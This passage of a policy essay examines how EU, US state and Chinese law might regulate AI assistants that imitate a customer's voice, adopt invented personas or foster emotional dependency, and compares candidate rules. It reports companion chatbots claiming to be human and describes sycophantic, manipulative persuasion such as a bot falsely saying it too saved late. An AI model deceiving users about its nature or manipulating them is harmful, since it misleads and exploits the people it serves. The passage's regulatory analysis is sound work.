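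Article 50 also requires companies to tell people when software uses their biometric data to sort them into categories, such as age groups, or to infer their emotions. If software guessed Ruth's age from her speech and chose an older voice for her, the company would probably have to tell her. Blending Daniel's voiceprint to create a closer match doesn't put him in a category, so it might not require a notice. An assistant that speaks more calmly when a user sounds stressed may need a notice about emotion recognition. In either case, the AI Act doesn't require the company to explain why it uses the software. The Act also classes emotion recognition as high-risk, but the stricter duties for high-risk systems don't start until 2 December 2027, according to FEDIL's *AI Act update*.

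Regulators could require companies to tell customers when a bot is imitating them. Eyal Zamir, in the review for Jotwell, is sceptical of disclosure duties in general, which have a poor record of changing what consumers do. But Zamir still thinks customers have a right to know about the imitation, even if knowing doesn't affect their behaviour, and adds that it may put them on guard.

A notice that left out the sales motive might only amuse Daniel or even flatter him. Before requiring a specific wording, a regulator could test several and count how many people still follow bad advice after reading each one.

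### Who controls a recording of a face or voice?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines biometric data as personal data that result from technical processing of someone's physical or behavioural characteristics and that allow or confirm their unique identification. A voiceprint that can log Daniel in to an account is therefore biometric data, while an ordinary photograph or recording of him is personal data but not automatically biometric.

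The GDPR's stricter rules for biometric data usually require explicit consent, but they apply only when a company processes the data "for the purpose of uniquely identifying" someone. Logging Daniel in has that purpose. When the company blends his voice, it already knows who he is and wants only to imitate how he sounds, so it could argue that the stricter rules don't apply. A regulator might reply that a voiceprint made for identification is still protected when the company reuses it.

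Even if the company won that argument, it would still need a legal basis for the blend and would have to tell Daniel how it uses his data. It also could not reuse the recording for a purpose incompatible with the original one, and using a security recording for sales looks incompatible. If Daniel objected to any use of his data for direct marketing, the company would have to stop. These rules may protect him better than the ban on manipulation, because they apply whether or not the voice changed his decision.

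The AI Act's own definition of biometric data is wider because it doesn't require that the data allow unique identification. Software that guesses Ruth's age from her speech can therefore fall under Article 50 even if it can't pick her out from other people.

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, passed in 2008, covers voiceprints and scans of face geometry. Before collecting either, a company must explain its specific purpose in writing and get a written release. The law applies even if the company never uses the data to identify anyone, although a federal appeals court held in 2024 that the data must be capable of identifying someone. Daniel's voiceprint can identify him, and a release for voice login might not cover using it for a sales agent. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless one, without proving any other harm. Since 2024, a person can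 generally recover only once for repeated collection, but 100,000 customers could still claim $100 million in total.

Illinois has a law that limits how companies can save people's voice samples and reuse them to increase sales, so Nautilus was too sweeping when it reported that no regulations prevent this. But the law exempts financial institutions that a federal financial privacy law already covers, so Daniel may get no help from it if his assistant belongs to a bank or an investment firm.

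Data laws also miss matching that uses no recording. A company needs no biometric data to choose an accent from a caller's area code, or to try two voices on each customer and keep the one that customer rates higher.

### Companion apps

Eleven US states had passed chatbot laws by June 2026 (Eichen and Leong, *Chatbot laws*, 2026). New York's took effect first, in November 2025. It applies to adults as well as children and requires companion apps to remind users every three hours in a long conversation that they are talking to AI (MultiState, *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026*, 2026). California's law followed in January 2026. It requires a companion app to display a notice that it is AI if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human, and to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts (California Legislature, *CA SB243*).

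Neither law would do much for Grace, who knows that her companion is a machine. They wouldn't help Daniel either. California's law excludes chatbots used only for customer service, as Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law* (2025) notes.

Laws in Washington and Oregon, which take effect on 1 January 2027, go further. Washington's law bans "manipulative engagement techniques" that create or prolong an emotional relationship with a minor. Mondaq's *Washington’s New AI Companion Chatbot Law* gives the example of emotional appeals that prompt minors to talk longer or more often. A persona that changed to keep a 15-year-old talking might break this rule, but the rule doesn't cover Grace because she is not a minor. Oregon's law lets people sue for $1,000 per violation, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026).

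Orrick also describes a Tennessee law that, since July 2026, has barred AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals. The law deals with only one kind of invented persona, so an assistant could still tell Daniel that it too started saving late.

China's rules, which took effect on 15 July 2026, come closest to a ban on sycophancy. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), they forbid companion services from excessively catering to users, inducing emotional dependency or damaging users' real relationships. They also forbid emotional manipulation that leads users to make unreasonable decisions against their own interests. The rules protect adults and cover audio and video as well as text, so they could apply to a voice or persona.

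It is unclear how much catering to users is excessive. The law firm's summary lists catering, dependency and damaged relationships as a single item, so it is also unclear whether catering alone breaks the rule. The largest fine is only about $30,000, but authorities can also order a company to stop providing the service.

China's measures exclude customer service, work assistants and services that answer factual questions, unless they offer ongoing emotional interaction. That boundary may be hard to apply. *AI Companions* (Linthicum, 2026), a report on a Stanford University workshop, describes companionship as "a mode of use, not only a product category", because people also turn to general assistants for emotional support. A person's use of an assistant may also change over time, from asking for recipes to confiding in it.

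Compliance is a problem even for the simplest duty, disclosing that a chatbot is an AI. In November 2026, the law scholar Andelka Phillips asked several companion chatbots whether they were human. Phillips reports in *The Ticker Tape* that one on Nastia called itself "fully flesh and blood", and that others on Character.ai and Kindroid also claimed to be human. This doesn't prove that the companies broke the law, because a notice may have appeared elsewhere on the screen and the rules depend on where the user is. But the European Commission expects providers to design systems that disclose that they are AI whenever a user asks.

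### Choosing a new rule

The table compares five possible rules in two cases. In the first, a company deliberately blends Daniel's voice into his assistant's. In the second, software learns from ratings to give people voices like their own, though nobody intended this.

| Rule | Deliberate blend | Match learned from ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on covert resemblance | Covered | Covered only if the ban includes unintended results |
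| Separate consent to use a face or voice | Covered | Missed, because the software uses no recording |
| Disclosure of matching | Covered | Missed unless the company checks for it |
| Mandatory testing | Covered if the voice increases overreliance | Covered if the voice increases overreliance |
| Audit access | Inspectors could find it | Inspectors could find it |

The main problem with a ban is vagueness. Some customers will always happen to sound like a stock voice, so a regulator would have to decide how much similarity is too much. Measuring similarity might also miss what makes a clone persuasive. *Voice “Cloning” is Style Transfer* (Zhou, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) found that listeners heard cloned voices as warmer and more authoritative than the originals, and trusted them more. A company could therefore argue that customers responded to the added warmth and authority rather than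 to the resemblance.

Regulators could forbid companies to use a customer's face or voice to make an assistant resemble that customer, unless the customer asked for it. Because the ban would apply to what a company does, companies could tell in advance whether they were complying, and they would not be punished for a coincidental resemblance. However, it would not cover a resemblance that the assistant learned from customers' ratings.

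A ban on all resemblance would also harm people who have lost their speech and use a clone of their own voice. They know whose voice it is, so a ban on only covert resemblance would not harm them. Lawmakers who want an explicit exception have a precedent in Article 50 of the EU AI Act. It requires AI-generated output to be marked, but the European Commission exempts custom voices that help people with disabilities communicate.

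Zamir does not see enough reason to ban cloned voices in marketing, and considers them less worrying than many other online manipulations. The mixed evidence on compliance supports this caution. However, a ban on covert use would do customers little harm, because anyone who wanted a matched voice could ask for one.

Requiring separate consent would preserve that choice, and Illinois shows that a law can require written permission for a specific purpose. But people often agree to things without reading them. A company might ask Daniel for permission while he was hurrying to set up voice login, then treat his agreement as permission to influence him. The European Commission accepts that consent can make a technique lawful, as when someone knowingly chooses a language course that uses subliminal methods. But Daniel could agree to a familiar voice without agreeing to be less likely to notice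 a bad fund. A consent rule should therefore let people refuse without losing the service, and should not excuse a company whose voice causes harm.

Disclosing the match is the cheapest option for companies, but it may achieve the least. Users already see many notices, and the Commission's guidelines warn of "banner blindness", where people stop noticing them. A company might also feel freer to use a persuasive voice after disclosing the match.

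Mandatory testing would target the harm directly, but a trial that compares reliance on right and wrong advice could need more than 9,000 people. Large companies could afford this more easily than small ones, and the results might be out of date after the next model update. China requires all companion services to carry out a safety assessment before launch, and another when they reach 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active ones. A regulator could use a similar threshold to require trials only from larger services that personalize their voices and give advice about money or health.

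A regulator would also have to choose a pass mark. It could fail any voice that makes people's decisions worse overall, but to judge that, it would have to decide how many missed opportunities are as bad as one ruined pension.

Without audit access, the other rules would be hard to enforce against covert matching. Anyone can complain to an authority about a breach of the AI Act, but Daniel can't complain about a blend he hasn't noticed. Inspectors who could read a company's experiment records might find it.

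Companies would object that those records contain trade secrets. The risk to customers is more serious, because each copy of their recordings could leak or reach someone they never dealt with. Phillips raises this concern about Character.ai, which filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026 while holding a vast store of intimate conversations that it might sell. Inspectors could reduce the risk by working within the company's own systems and testing them with synthetic voices, so that no customer's recordings left the company.
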